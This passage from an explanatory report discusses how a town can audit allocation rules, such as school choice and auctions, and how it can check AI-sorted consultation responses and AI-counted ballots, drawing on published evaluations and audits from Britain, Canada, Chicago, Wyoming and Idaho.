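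Unlike a count, which produces one result that everyone sees, an allocation gives each person a separate result. A wrong result may harm a single child without changing any published total.

### How many people must pool what they know

Grigoryan and Möller (2024), in *Auditability in School Choice*, measure how hard it is for applicants to catch a departure from the promised rule. Suppose a group of applicants pool their rankings, priority scores and results. They can prove a departure if the rule could not have given them those results, whatever everyone else had submitted. The auditability index is the smallest group size that guarantees that, for any departure, some group no larger than this can prove it:

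index of φ = max over θ and μ ≠ φ(θ) of min { |A′| : A′ detects μ }

θ stands for all the applicants' rankings and scores, φ(θ) for the allocation the rule φ gives, μ for a different allocation the executor announces, and A′ for a group of applicants. The "min" finds the smallest group that can prove a particular departure, and the "max" picks the departure that is hardest to prove.

Grigoryan and Möller calculated the index for three common rules:

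- **Serial dictatorship:** applicants choose in a publicly known order, and each takes their favourite remaining place. The index is 2.
- **Immediate acceptance:** each school first considers only the pupils who listed it first, and gives final places to those with the highest scores. Any places left go to pupils who listed it second, and so on. The index is also 2.
- **Deferred acceptance:** pupils apply down their lists, but a school holds its best applicants only provisionally and drops one if a higher-scoring pupil applies later. A dropped pupil applies to the next school on their list, and places become final when the rejections stop. The index is the total number of applicants.

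A small case shows why the results differ so much. Three schools, Hill, Lake and Mill, have one place each.

| Pupil | Ranking | Score at Hill | Score at Lake | Correct place | Announced place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | Hill, Lake, Mill | 50 | 90 | Hill | Lake |
| Ben | Lake, Hill, Mill | 90 | 50 | Lake | Hill |
| Cara | Mill, Hill, Lake | 70 | 70 | Mill | Mill |

Each pupil has a different first choice, so all three rules give every pupil the school they want most. But the executor announces an allocation that swaps Ana's and Ben's schools.

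Suppose the order under serial dictatorship was Cara, Ana, Ben. Ana can't prove alone that the allocation broke the rules, because Cara might have taken the place at Hill before her. Once Ben reveals that he has the place, the two of them can prove it, because he chose after Ana. Under immediate acceptance, their two lists are again enough, because Ana listed Hill first and Ben listed it second, so Hill should have taken her before considering him.

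Under deferred acceptance, Ana and Ben can't prove the error even together. If Cara had listed Hill first and Mill second, the rule would have run like this:

1. Ana and Cara apply to Hill, which keeps Cara (70) and rejects Ana (50).
2. Ana applies to Lake, which keeps her (90) and drops Ben (50).
3. Ben applies to Hill, which keeps him (90) and drops Cara (70).
4. Cara applies to Mill and gets the place.

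This is the allocation the executor announced. Only Cara can rule it out, by revealing that she listed Mill first. Leaving out Ana or Ben instead doesn't work either, because the missing pupil might have listed their announced school first. The proof in *Auditability in School Choice* extends this case to any number of applicants, so with 300 pupils, 299 families could pool everything they know and still have no proof.

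The swap is hard to expose because it is stable: no pupil prefers a school that admitted someone with a lower score there. Ana would rather be at Hill, where Ben outscores her, and Ben would rather be at Lake, where Ana outscores him. When only one stable allocation exists, any other allocation passes over some pupil for a lower-scoring one, and those two can prove it. However, Grigoryan and Möller's *A Theory of Auditability for Allocation Mechanisms* (2024) finds that two people are rarely enough, and that the index for deferred acceptance tends to be large.

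The index also affects how likely a partial audit is to prove an error. If two applicants' files together prove an error, an auditor who sees a random 90% of the files has about an 81% chance (0.9 × 0.9) of having both. In the worst case for deferred acceptance, the chance is zero, because a single missing file could explain the whole result. Sampling is therefore much less useful here than in the ballot count, where about 200 ballots had to be misread to reverse the result.

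### Honest rankings or easy proof

Deferred acceptance still has an important advantage: a family can't gain by misreporting its preferences, as it often can under immediate acceptance. Suppose Dan has the highest score at his local school but prefers a popular one across town. Under immediate acceptance, if he lists the popular school first and misses out, the local school may already have filled with pupils who listed it first, and his high score there won't help. Parents who understand this will list the local school first, while those who don't may lose a place they could have had.

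Many American districts have switched from immediate to deferred acceptance since the early 2000s, possibly for this reason. Grigoryan and Möller list Boston, New York City and Chicago among the districts that use deferred acceptance, while Miami-Dade, Seattle and many others use immediate acceptance.

Compromises between the two rules don't make proof any easier. Some systems process pupils' choices in blocks, with acceptances provisional within a block and final at its end. With one choice per block, this is immediate acceptance, but with two or more, the index rises to the total number of applicants. Grigoryan and Möller also found that top trading cycles, a rule under which pupils in effect trade their priorities, is hard to audit.

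Serial dictatorship avoids the trade-off, since applicants lose nothing by ranking honestly and two people can together prove any departure from the rules. But it uses one order for every school, so it can't favour siblings at one school and neighbours at another. That may be unacceptable for school places, but it matters little for the town's 30 allotment gardens. The town could roll dice to put the 120 applicants in a single order and let them choose gardens in turn. This check assumes that every place is filled, so the town should also publish how many gardens it has let. Otherwise, an official could keep one back for a friend.

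### Auctions and votes

Auctions have a similar trade-off. Suppose three people submit sealed bids of 100, 60 and 40 for a market stall. In a first-price sale, the highest bidder wins and pays 100. If the seller charges any other price, the winner sees the error at once. If the seller gives the stall to the person who bid 60, the two highest bidders can prove the error by comparing their bids, so the index is 2.

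In a second-price sale, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose there are three bidders and the second-highest bid is 60. If the seller charges 95, the winner can't prove this is wrong, because someone else might have bid 95. Even if the winner compares bids with the person who bid 60, the third bidder might have bid 95. All three have to compare bids to prove that the seller overcharged the winner by 35. If the seller can invent a fourth bidder, they also need a list of participants that the seller didn't write. Grigoryan and Möller show that the index of a second-price sale equals the number of bidders, whatever the bids are. The advantage of a second-price sale is that people can safely bid what the stall is worth to them, whereas a first-price sale gives them a reason to bid less.

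Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li studied a narrower problem in their 2020 paper *Credible Auctions*. They call an auction credible if the seller can't profit from breaking the rules without at least one bidder being able to notice. The charge of 95 shows that a sealed second-price sale isn't credible, since the seller has seen the bid of 100 and knows that charging 95 won't be noticed. In an open auction with a rising price, the seller doesn't know how high the last bidder will go, so inventing a rival bid could lose the sale. Akbarpour and Li proved that, under standard assumptions and with a suitable minimum price, such an auction is credible and also makes honest bidding safe. But their definition covers only cheating that profits the seller, so it excludes a software error that favours nobody, whereas the auditability index covers both errors and fraud.

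For the town's vote, the index is 5,001 rather than 2. If the footbridge won but the town announced the playground, the footbridge's supporters would have to show that the playground couldn't have won. Pooling 5,000 of their ballots wouldn't be enough, because the other 5,000 residents might all have voted for the playground and the dice might have broken the tie in its favour. Grigoryan and Möller prove that, with an odd number of voters, no rule that treats all voters alike has a lower index than majority voting.

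A random sample of 156 ballots is enough for the auditor because it only has to make a false winner unlikely, whereas residents pooling their ballots would have to rule one out completely. The auditor also reads the paper ballots directly, whereas residents would have to give up the secrecy of their votes and could lie about how they had voted.

### Published cut-offs

A school's cut-off is the lowest score among the pupils it admitted. If a school authority publishes the cut-offs, each pupil can check whether they got their favourite among the schools whose cut-offs they reached, without learning anything about another child. In *Improving Transparency and Verifiability in School Admissions*, Hakimov and Raghavan (2026) distinguish two doubts that such feedback can address. The verifiability problem is whether the authority computed a pupil's place correctly, and the transparency problem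 is whether it used the promised procedure at all.

In the three-school case, the correct cut-offs are 50 at both Hill and Lake. Ana scored 50 at Hill, so she can see that she should have a place there, and she no longer needs Ben or Cara to prove it. But if the executor calculates the cut-offs from its own false allocation, it will publish 90 for both schools. Ana will see that her 50 falls short of Hill's 90, and Ben will see the same at Lake, so neither will complain.

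This is why cut-offs can help a lot but don't remove the worst case. Grigoryan and Möller prove that the index for deferred acceptance stays at the total number of applicants even if the authority publishes the cut-offs, everyone's rankings and the whole allocation but keeps the scores private.

Hakimov and Raghavan counter false information by combining cut-offs with what they call predictable procedures. These have several stages, and pupils learn from their own experience of each stage. According to *Prof. Rustam Hakimov*, HEC Lausanne's summary of a talk on this work, with both in place a corrupt organiser can't switch the procedure or give out false information without being detected. The drawback for a town is that families would have to respond several times instead of submitting one list.

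Reserved places make checking harder, and policies that sound almost the same can differ widely in their index, the number of families it takes to prove an error. Suppose a school has 100 places and reserves 20 for low-income pupils. According to Grigoryan and Möller, the index is 22 if the school fills the reserved places first and at least 81 if it fills the 80 open places first.

The comparison may have a different result if cut-offs are published. Hu and Zhang, in *Verifiable affirmative action in school admissions* (2025), want pupils to be able to confirm both their school and the type of place they hold from their own scores and the cut-offs. They insist that pupils use one consistent rule to do this, because complex rules are likely to confuse them. The design they highlight gives a pupil a reserved place only if the pupil can't get an open one, which resembles filling the open places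 first. A town should therefore decide what it will publish before it decides which places to fill first.

### An auditor with all the data

The most direct solution is to let an outside auditor see every ranking and score and rerun the rule. Only the auditor then sees the private data, and the index no longer matters because nobody has to assemble a group of families. An ordinary computer can rerun a fixed rule like deferred acceptance very quickly.

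The auditor still needs to know that the list of applicants is complete. In 2020, an error by Boston's school district prevented many students from applying to its selective exam schools. Grigoryan and Möller note that a student's tutor discovered the problem, not the district's internal audit. Rerunning the rule on the applications the district had received would not have exposed the error, because those students' applications were missing.

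The auditor could also ask the executor for a certificate. For deferred acceptance, this would be a list of every application and rejection in order, including the higher-scoring applicants who filled the school at the moment of each rejection. No valid list leads to the swap of Ana and Ben. Hill could reject Ana only for Ben, who would apply to Hill only after Lake had rejected him for Ana. But Ana would apply to Lake only after Hill had rejected her, so neither rejection could come first. A certificate showing only that the allocation is stable would not be enough, because the swap is stable too.

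If the town has published a cryptographic commitment to all the applications, a zero-knowledge proof could show that the allocation followed from them, so even an auditor would not have to read them. Grigoryan and Möller present their index as a complement to such methods, for when cryptography is unavailable or impractical.

*Arrovian Efficiency and Auditability in Discrete Mechanism Design* (Pycia and Ünver, 2022) limits what each person reveals in another way. It calls a rule auditable if people can refute a false result by comparing it with a single alternative, each stating only which of the two they prefer. Deferred acceptance fails this test as well. Ana and Ben would both say they prefer the correct allocation to the swap, and Cara, who gets Mill either way, would have no preference. They would give the same answers if Cara had listed Hill first, which would make the swap correct,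 so their answers cannot show that the swap is false.

### False claims that leave no trace

Rerunning the rule also doesn't show whether the scores were deserved. Families may claim priority because of an address, a sibling at the school or a low income. *Selective Verification of Priority Claims in School Choice* (Bansal, Ertemel and colleagues, 2026) cites several cases, including one in Ahmedabad, India, where the authorities cancelled admissions reserved for low-income families after finding that the income claims were false.

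Checking only the claims that won someone a place saves effort, but Bansal and colleagues show that it can miss a false claim that changed the result. Suppose Cara did list Hill first, but scored 70 there instead of 40 because she falsely claimed to have a sibling at the school. Her claim pushes Ana out of Hill and sets off the four steps above. Cara ends up at Mill, so nobody checks her claim at Hill, even though it made Ana and Ben lose their first choices.

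Bansal and colleagues instead check a claim only when it could change a school's current choice, given the other claims still unchecked. They prove that if each check is accurate, this always gives the same allocation as checking every claim in advance. In their simulations with truthful claims, checking every claim took 4,214 checks on average, their method about 1,000 (roughly one per pupil), and checking only the claims behind final places about 800.

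The test of the shortcut used 12,500 claims that had mattered at some point but hadn't won the final place. Making these claims false one at a time changed the allocation in only 37 cases, or about 0.3%, but each of those changes moved 4.2 pupils on average. These figures come from simulated schools and don't show how often families make false claims. They do suggest that the shortcut saves a town little work, since the method that catches every such case needs only about a quarter more checks.

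### The Chicago audit

Chicago's school admissions show how much can go wrong outside the allocation rule itself. At the request of the school system's Inspector General, the central admissions office audited every pupil admitted in 2016–17 to a traditional elementary school outside their neighbourhood. Those pupils should have been admitted through a central lottery or a later application to the same office. According to the Chicago Board of Education Office of Inspector General's *Annual Report* (2019), nearly 6,900 of more than 18,200 admissions (38%) failed the audit, and 93% of the 421 schools had at least one failure.

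Most of the failures came from schools bypassing the central office. Some principals screened applicants for grades and attendance, and some gave preference to the children of staff. Others moved nursery pupils from outside the neighbourhood straight into kindergarten without a lottery place, while other families were on long waiting lists. WTTW's *CPS Watchdog* (2018) describes a principal at an overcrowded school who enrolled her four children, her niece and nephew, and the children of a teacher and a custodian. The central office could find no record of the required applications. In other cases, pupils went through the central office but jumped the waiting list.

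Some failures had causes other than favouritism. Several principals told the Office of Inspector General that they had never been trained in the admissions rules, or had learned the wrong ones from their predecessors. Other failures may have been paperwork errors. More than 1,000 failures came from 70 schools that had opted out of the district's guide to schools, and WTTW reported that the district's policies didn't clearly cover them.

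All of these are failures by people applying the rules, or gaps in the rules themselves. None of the causes the Inspector General described was a fault in the lottery's algorithm. Even a perfect proof that the lottery had run correctly would not have revealed them, because it would have covered only the places the lottery gave out. The auditors found them by starting from the enrolled pupils and looking for each one's application.

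The district's new online system was designed to let principals accept only the next child on the waiting list. The central office also said auditors could now see more easily when schools made offers and when waiting lists ran out. The town can do the same check on its allotments in an afternoon by visiting the 30 gardens and comparing the keyholders with the list of winners.

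## Checking work that calls for judgement

Anyone with the list of winners can check whether the right people are using the allotments, but some of the work that towns give to AI has no such list to check against. Suppose the town has chosen the footbridge and asks residents to comment on the design. One writes, "My mother won't cross it after dark, and her scooter won't get up that ramp." An AI sorting the comments by theme might put this one under lighting, step-free access or both, and a careful reader might add personal safety. The checker can't determine from the resident's words alone which themes are correct.

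Sorting responses takes two steps. Theme generation produces a list of themes, and theme mapping labels each response with every theme it mentions. Officials can then report how often each theme came up. Mapping is easier to score, but even perfect mapping misses any theme that isn't on the list.

### Scoring the labels

The usual score is called F1. Suppose a reader labels a response with lighting, access and cost, while the AI labels it with lighting and access. Precision is the share of the AI's themes that the reader also chose, here 2 out of 2, or 1. Recall is the share of the reader's themes that the AI found, here 2 out of 3, or about 0.67. F1 combines the two:

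F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × 0.67 / 1.67 = 0.8

If the AI had also chosen noise, which the reader hadn't, precision and F1 would both have been 0.67. Evaluators usually calculate F1 for each response and then average the scores.

Percentage agreement overstates how well the AI identifies themes, because most themes are absent from most responses. An AI that gave this response none of the 16 themes would still agree with the reader on 13 of them, or 81%, but its F1 would be 0. Another measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for the agreement expected by chance, so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In one test in the Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025), the tool agreed with people on 93% of labelling decisions, but kappa was 0.71 and F1 was 0.75.

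An F1 of 0.75 may be better than it looks, because the human reader's labels can also be wrong. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) mentions an earlier test in which two reviewers scored 0.81 against each other and chose exactly the same themes for only 62% of responses. An AI that scored 0.81 against one of them would have been about as consistent as a second person. Evaluators therefore compare an AI's score with the agreement between people instead of with a perfect 1.

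The comparison depends on who those people are. In the Department for Transport's tests, paid online workers agreed with one another at kappas of 0.34 to 0.54, depending on the question. Two of the department's researchers, who had built their list of themes together, reached 0.77 on a different question. Vague themes also lower agreement, so an AI can match people simply because the themes are unclear. When two people agree poorly, the town should define its themes better and test again before it concludes that the AI works well.

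### The British evaluations

The Incubator for AI, the government team that built Consult, ran all three of the Consult evaluations below. The Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute built the Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) together and also evaluated it. The builders published some unflattering results, but no outside body ran any of these studies.

In the Scottish trial, six reviewers divided the responses about cosmetic procedures among themselves. Each reviewer saw a response with Consult's themes already ticked and could change the ticks. Makinson and colleagues report that reviewers left 60% of responses unchanged and that Consult's F1 was 0.76. Reviewers took a median of 23 seconds per response. Because only one person checked each response, the trial itself couldn't measure how much reviewers agreed with each other.

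For the Independent Water Commission's review of water company regulation in England and Wales, evaluators compared Consult with two groups of reviewers. Consult scored 0.79 against one group and 0.82 against the other, while the groups scored 0.74 against each other, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. The reviewers probably saw Consult's themes first. The announcement doesn't specify this, but it describes experts checking the results, and the Department for Transport's summary of the same evaluation mentions reviewers adding themes to about 12% of responses.

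The UK government also announced that Consult agreed with at least one of the groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. This comparison gives Consult two chances to match, but each group only one. If each pair among three readers agreed 55% of the time, any one reader could match at least one of the other two up to 77.5% of the time. The counting method could therefore account for most of the 28-point gap.

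The largest study concerned a Department for Work and Pensions consultation on disability benefits. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) describes how 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses in two phases, all starting from the themes Consult had assigned. Two reviewers independently checked each of 17,000 responses and agreed with each other at an F1 of 0.710. A single reviewer then checked each of the remaining 70,738 responses. Reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged in 73% of these, giving Consult an F1 of 0.816.

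The Incubator for AI concluded that Consult agreed with reviewers more than they agreed with each other. But the two agreement scores come from different phases, and policy experts gave further feedback on the themes between those phases. The study has no score for agreement between two reviewers after that feedback.

In the first phase of a smaller test, on responses from an organised campaign, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against the two reviewers, slightly below their 0.48 against each other. In the next phase, it scored about 0.86 against a single reviewer. Better themes may explain much of the rise, but nobody measured whether agreement between people rose as well.

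| Evaluation | Did reviewers see the AI's answer first? | AI against people (F1) | People against each other (F1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consult, Scottish trial | Yes | 0.76 | Not measured |
| Consult, Independent Water Commission | Probably | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Consult, Work and Pensions | Yes | 0.816 | 0.710 (earlier phase) |
| CAT, test questions | No | 0.75 | Measured by kappa instead |
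| CAT, live consultations | Yes | 0.93 | Measured by kappa, on one question |

### Blind review and review that starts from the AI's answer

The Department for Transport checked CAT's labels with both blind and non-blind reviews. In the blind review, people labelled about 9,100 responses to 11 test questions without seeing the AI's labels, and CAT's F1 was 0.75. In the non-blind review, social researchers looked at CAT's labels for 720 responses to seven questions from live consultations and changed those they disagreed with, which gave an F1 of 0.93.

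The questions differed, and the department had improved the tool for some of the live consultations, so not all of the gap is due to the type of review. But the second type will tend to give a higher score, because it measures both whether people accept an answer and whether they would have reached it themselves.

Suppose a reviewer gets 100 responses. On 70, the AI chose the same themes the reviewer would have chosen. On 20 its themes are different but defensible, and on 10 they are plainly wrong. A blind comparison finds 70 matches. A reviewer who sees the AI's themes and corrects only the plain errors leaves 90 unchanged, and a tired reviewer who misses half of those errors leaves 95. Accepting the 20 defensible answers may be reasonable, but the 95% figure also includes five errors that nobody caught and doesn't distinguish them from the rest.

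The department's precision scores fit this account. Precision was 0.71 in the blind test, so people had not chosen about three in ten of the themes that CAT assigned to a typical response. It was 0.96 in the live review, where researchers removed only about one theme in 25. The blind score may be lower partly because, when building most of the blind answers, the department kept only themes that at least two of three online workers had chosen, which discards themes that only one careful reader noticed.

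There are few comparisons with trained staff, but they show a similar pattern. On 50 responses to one question in the blind test, CAT's kappa with a researcher was 0.60, lower than the 0.77 between two researchers. On 50 responses to a survey of residents of Kharkiv, Ukraine, where officials had seen CAT's labels, CAT's kappa with people was 0.92, higher than the 0.75 between people. CAT's kappa with the online workers, who also worked blind, was 0.02 to 0.05 higher than the kappa between workers on all eight questions.

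An earlier test of Consult also seems to have been blind. DSIT's *Consult*, the science department's public record of the tool, describes how two policy advisers each labelled 200 responses to each of three questions, while a senior colleague supplied the answers he or she considered correct. The advisers matched the senior colleague on 70% to 73% of themes. Consult matched the senior colleague on 62%, the same rate at which the advisers matched each other. That version used GPT-4o, and a current model might well do better.

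Reviewing the AI's answers is still worthwhile. It corrects errors before publication, and officials may reasonably want to know whether they could approve the labels. But to measure the AI's accuracy, a town needs people to label at least some responses without seeing the AI's labels.

Theme lists raise the same problem. Working blind, CAT found 75% of the themes that people had found. In live use, the figure was 90%, but there a theme counted as missed only if reviewers noticed it was missing and added it. Reviewers added no themes in two of the four live consultations.

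Reviewers must read more responses if they hope to find rarer themes. If each of 15 themes appears in 5% of responses, reviewers should read 120 to be about 95% confident of seeing them all, according to the Department for Transport's model. A sample of that size would more than half the time miss a point that only one resident in 200 makes, such as that the approach path floods in winter.

### When a good score hides a changed ranking

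Officials often care more about which concerns were most common than about exact percentages. For one question in the Scottish trial, Consult found theme A in 318 responses and theme B in 277. After the reviewers' corrections, A had 250 and B had 329, so B became the most common theme.

Makinson and colleagues describe the effect on rankings as negligible, noting that no theme for this question moved more than one place and that the same three themes stayed in the top three. That is fair if policymakers treat the top three alike, but the corrections changed which theme ranked first, which matters if the minister plans to act on the main concern.

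Most of the distortion came from errors in different directions. Reviewers removed theme A from 84 responses and added it to 16, but removed theme B from 18 and added it to 70. An average over all themes and questions, such as the 0.76, can't show this difference.

In the Department for Transport's blind results, a higher F1 did not always mean closer agreement on the order of themes. The department measured that agreement by rank correlation, where 1 means the same order. One question had an F1 of 0.66 and a rank correlation of 0.96, while another had an F1 of 0.71 but a rank correlation of only 0.51. Most themes in the second question were nearly tied, so a few changed labels could reorder them.

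Near ties are common in real consultations. For one question about the future of the water system, the Independent Water Commission (2025) reported climate resilience as a theme in 11% of 361 responses, holistic water management in 10%, and regulation and accountability in 9%. One percentage point is fewer than four responses, so changing a handful of labels could reorder these themes.

CAT gives its users a margin of error for each theme, but the margin reflects sampling variation, not labelling mistakes. The tool draws 1,000 random resamples from the responses it has labelled and measures how much each theme's share varies, so the resamples contain the same labelling mistakes. If CAT labels every mention of "the dark" as lighting, it will report too large a share for lighting and still show a narrow margin of error.

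The department makes formal review of the mapping optional. It argues that people choose whether to respond, so the percentages don't represent the public anyway, and that a rare point may matter more than a popular one. Optional review is reasonable when a report only lists the concerns people raised, but a report that ranks them, or a decision that depends on the ranking, needs evidence that the order is right.

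### What outsiders could test in Canada

Canada's innovation ministry disclosed a good deal about how it used AI to sort about 64,600 public responses in 2025. It named its models, mentioned human review, and reported consulting outside research experts, who suggested a way to refine the search for minority opinions. It acknowledged that parts of its report paraphrased or copied the AI's output, and cautioned that its conclusions did not give a detailed view of the responses. It also published the responses.

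ISED reported a 90% success rate but never defined success, as BetaKit pointed out, so outsiders can't interpret the figure. ISED says reviewers "validated and refined" the AI's analyses, so they seem to have started from the AI's answers. If so, the 90% may be closer to CAT's 0.93 than to its 0.75. Using models from four companies doesn't resolve this uncertainty, because models from different companies make many of the same errors and ISED didn't explain whether the models checked one another or did separate jobs.

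The lack of numbers for each theme is a bigger obstacle. According to the ministry's report, respondents "strongly" emphasised the need to attract and keep AI talent. An outsider could label a random sample of the published responses and write a new summary, but couldn't use the sample to test the ministry's. If 15% of the sample mentioned talent, the outsider couldn't tell whether that supported or contradicted the ministry's description.

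BetaKit's keyword count found language about economic benefits in 35.6% of entries and language about harms in 34.6%. This is useful as a rough check on the balance of the summary. But the count includes every mention of a topic, whatever the opinion, so someone who called ethics rules a waste of time would have added to the total for harms. One consultation question was how to keep research "ethically grounded", so some people may have just repeated its wording. When BetaKit asked how the ministry had weighted the responses, the minister's office referred it to the summary and the data file.

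Geist checked a later step, the writing, by comparing the expert papers with their summary. Some experts wanted quick regulation, while others warned that broad rules would slow the use of AI and hurt Canadian firms. The summary presented trust as a goal they agreed on. An AI could label every paper correctly under "trust and safety" and still write the same passage, so a good F1 for the labels is weak evidence that the prose is accurate.

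### A blind check for the town

Suppose 2,000 residents comment on the footbridge. The AI reports that 34% mention lighting and 30% mention step-free access, and the council has money to improve only one of them. The town could check the ranking as follows:

1. The contractor that runs the AI lodges its labels for all 2,000 responses with the county archive.
2. The outside auditor draws a random sample of 400 from the numbered list of everything received, including any responses set aside as automated.
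3. Two people label the sample blind, using the published definitions of the themes, and note any point that the list doesn't cover. A third person settles their disagreements, also without seeing the AI's labels.
4. The auditor compares the settled labels with the AI's. For each theme and each group of respondents, the auditor counts the labels that the AI wrongly added separately from those it missed.
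5. The town publishes the corrected shares and states whether the errors could change the ranking.

The auditor shouldn't let the AI pick doubtful cases in place of a random sample. The Department for Transport found that its models gave their own labels probabilities close to 100% every time, even when human reviewers judged the label wrong.

The table shows two possible results. For simplicity, we assume that no response in the sample needs more than one correction and that the AI's shares in the sample match those in the full set.

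| Result in the sample of 400 | Case 1 | Case 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lighting labels removed / added | 20 / 20 | 30 / 10 |
| Access labels removed / added | 14 / 14 | 8 / 20 |
| Decisions on which the AI and people agree | 91.5% | 91.5% |
| Corrected lead for lighting, in points | 4 | −4 |
| 95% range for that lead, in points | 0.4 to 7.6 | −7.5 to −0.5 |

In both cases, the AI makes 68 errors in 800 decisions and would meet a 90% standard. In case 1 the errors cancel out, so lighting keeps its four-point lead. In case 2, lighting loses a net 20 responses, or five points, and access gains a net 12, or three points. Lighting's lead becomes 4 − 5 − 3 = −4, which puts access ahead by four points.

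The range allows for the fact that people labelled only 400 of the 2,000 responses. Its margin on each side is

1.96 × √(*v* / *n*) × √(1 − *n* / *N*)

where *n* is 400, *N* is 2,000 and *v* is the variance of the correction to the lead from one response to the next. In case 1, *v* is 68/400, or 0.17, and the margin is 3.6 points. With a sample of only 100 and the same rate of errors, the margin would be about 7.9 points. The town would then have to report that it couldn't tell which theme was ahead, and either label more responses or treat the two as tied.

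These ranges don't cover disagreement between the two readers, so the auditor should also calculate the lead separately from each reader's original labels, before the third person settled any differences. If one reader's labels put lighting ahead and the other's put access ahead, the order depends on how the readers interpret the themes, and a larger sample wouldn't fix that. The council could define "lighting" more tightly and have the sample labelled again, or it could accept that the comments don't show which theme ranks higher.

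To report results by group, the auditor needs a separate sample from each group. If 60 of the 2,000 responses came from residents who dictated their comments to a support worker, a random sample of 400 would include only about 12 of them. The auditor can instead have people label all 60, then weight them by their share of the 2,000 responses when calculating the overall figures. If the AI often missed mobility problems described in unusual words, it would do the most harm to the people for whom access matters most, but its errors would hardly change the average.

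The British studies found little sign of such gaps, but both had limits. The Incubator for AI reported that reviewers in the benefits consultation changed Consult's labels on 27.0% of responses from people who reported a disability or health condition and 27.6% of responses from those who didn't. Because reviewers started from Consult's answers, the similar rates could also mean that they accepted mistakes equally often in both groups. The Department for Transport's blind comparison found only small differences between groups, but all its respondents came from an online research panel. Only 11 were 70 or older and only seven had no formal qualifications, which was too few to analyse.

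The auditor should also check the written summary. If it claims that "most residents who mentioned the ramp found it too steep", the town should publish the exact number and give the auditor a list of the responses the claim relies on. The auditor can then read a random sample of the listed responses, along with some unlisted ones that mention the ramp.

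## What to do when the report and the check disagree

Suppose the dice pick ballot 4,402 for the town's audit. The auditor reads a mark for the playground, looks up the AI's log and finds "footbridge". The AI may have misread the mark, but the auditor may also have misread it, or pulled ballot 4,420 from the stack by mistake. The town should find out which of these happened before it corrects anything.

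The same four steps work for a ballot, a school place or a grant application:

1. Freeze the records. The clerks reseal the ballots, the archive copies every file, and the contractor leaves the AI and its instructions exactly as they were during the count.
2. Find which claim failed. A total that doesn't match suggests missing or extra ballots, while a single line that doesn't match suggests a misreading.
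3. Find who erred. Follow the item from its source to the published result and look for the first record that differs from the one before it. The fault may lie with the executor, with whoever kept a record, or with the checker.
4. Correct the item, recount everything or rerun the decision, under a rule that the town wrote before the vote.

Freezing the system comes first because a well-meant repair can destroy evidence. If the contractor updates the AI overnight and the new version reads ballot 4,402 correctly, nobody may ever learn why the old version misread it.

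### Tracing one ballot

The town has four records of ballot 4,402: the paper ballot, the scan, the archived copy of the AI's reply and the log entry. Two people, one from each campaign, read the paper ballot again without having seen either answer.

| Paper, second reading | Scan | AI's reply | Log | What went wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Playground | Playground | Footbridge | Footbridge | The AI misread the mark |
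| Playground | Playground | Playground | Footbridge | The contractor's software changed the reply |
| Playground | Footbridge | Footbridge | Footbridge | The scan doesn't show this ballot |
| Footbridge | Footbridge | Footbridge | Footbridge | The auditor misread the ballot or pulled the wrong one |

If the two readers disagree, they look for the mark among the pictures in the counting rule. If that doesn't settle it, the auditor can treat the ballot like a missing ballot and count it against the announced winner.

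If the records show that the AI misread the mark, the auditor has to read 327 ballots instead of 156. A sample of 156 is no longer enough because, if the AI had misread 200 ballots in the footbridge's favour, enough for a tie, the sample would contain at most one of them about 18% of the time, well above the 5% risk limit. A second such error would raise the sample to 497. If errors keep turning up, the clerks read all 10,000 ballots, which ten people could do in a long day, and their count replaces the AI's.

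The contractor may have a good explanation for the error, such as ink from the numbering stamp across the voter's mark. The auditor must still count the error, because the sample represents thousands of ballots that nobody has reread, and the stamp may have smudged some of those too. One misreading in 156 would mean about 64 in the whole count, though a single error is a very rough guide. The clerks can use the explanation to look for more smudged ballots.

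If the contractor's software changed the reply, a computer can quickly compare all 10,000 replies with the log to find any other changed replies. If the scan is wrong, the clerks' published hash shows whether anyone has altered the file since the hash was published. In both cases the log differs from the paper, so the larger sample is still necessary. The sample stays at 156 only if the auditor made the mistake, and the auditor should then publish both readings.

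### When the checkers are wrong

An auditor who misreads one ballot in a hundred would produce one or two false mismatches in a sample of 156, even if the AI had made no errors.

Wyoming had its counties count about 5% of their ballots by hand in 2026 and compare the results with the machines'. In November, Campbell County found 10 discrepancies, and its auditors traced all 10 to the people counting by hand, according to Wyoming Public Media's *23 counties confirm machine tabulator accuracy after hand count audit*. Across the state, the most common mistake was misjudging an overvote, where a voter marks too many choices, or an undervote, where a voter marks none. Park County's count also matched, though it "took some double-checking", according to the Powell Tribune's *Hand count audit matches machines' results* (2026).

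The counters worked in teams and took their time. *The hands behind the hand count* (Wyoming Public Media, 2026) describes Albany County's audit of the primary, in which each team had two people reading ballots and two recording them, and the clerk's staff helped without counting. The checking was also inexpensive, with county estimates for the November audit ranging from about $70 to $500.

Several counties resolved their discrepancies the same day, mostly by counting again. Recounting is sensible, but a team that recounts only when it disagrees with the machine, and stops as soon as it agrees, will never find a mistake of its own that matches the machine's. The town's second readers therefore shouldn't know which answer came from the AI, and they should also reread some ballots on which the auditor and the AI agreed.

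Idaho's state auditors found an error in Benewah County, which counts every ballot by hand. The six audited precincts had reported 2,170 ballots in November 2026, but the audit team could find only 2,134, according to the Gem State Chronicle. One precinct had reported 31 too many. The team thought 11 of these were pages that absentee voters hadn't returned, since each voter had up to five sheets, but it couldn't explain the other 20. The poll workers had counted the ballots at the end of 13- to 14-hour shifts.

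Washington County, which is about the same size, uses scanners, and its audit matched exactly on all 2,183 ballots. But in Adams County a scanner recorded no vote for attorney general on 11 ballots. The voters had marked the party label instead of the oval, and the auditors could easily see whom they meant.

The third step can end without an answer, as it did with the 20 ballots in Benewah. The town should then say so and ask whether the unexplained ballots could have changed the winner. If the lead was 400, for example, 20 ballots would not matter.

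### Choosing the remedy before the vote

Each of the five claims about the town's count needs its own remedy.

| Claim that failed | Remedy | When the town must vote again |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only eligible residents' ballots went in | Compare the number of bad ballots with the lead, since nobody can pick them out of the mixed pile | The bad ballots equal or outnumber the lead |
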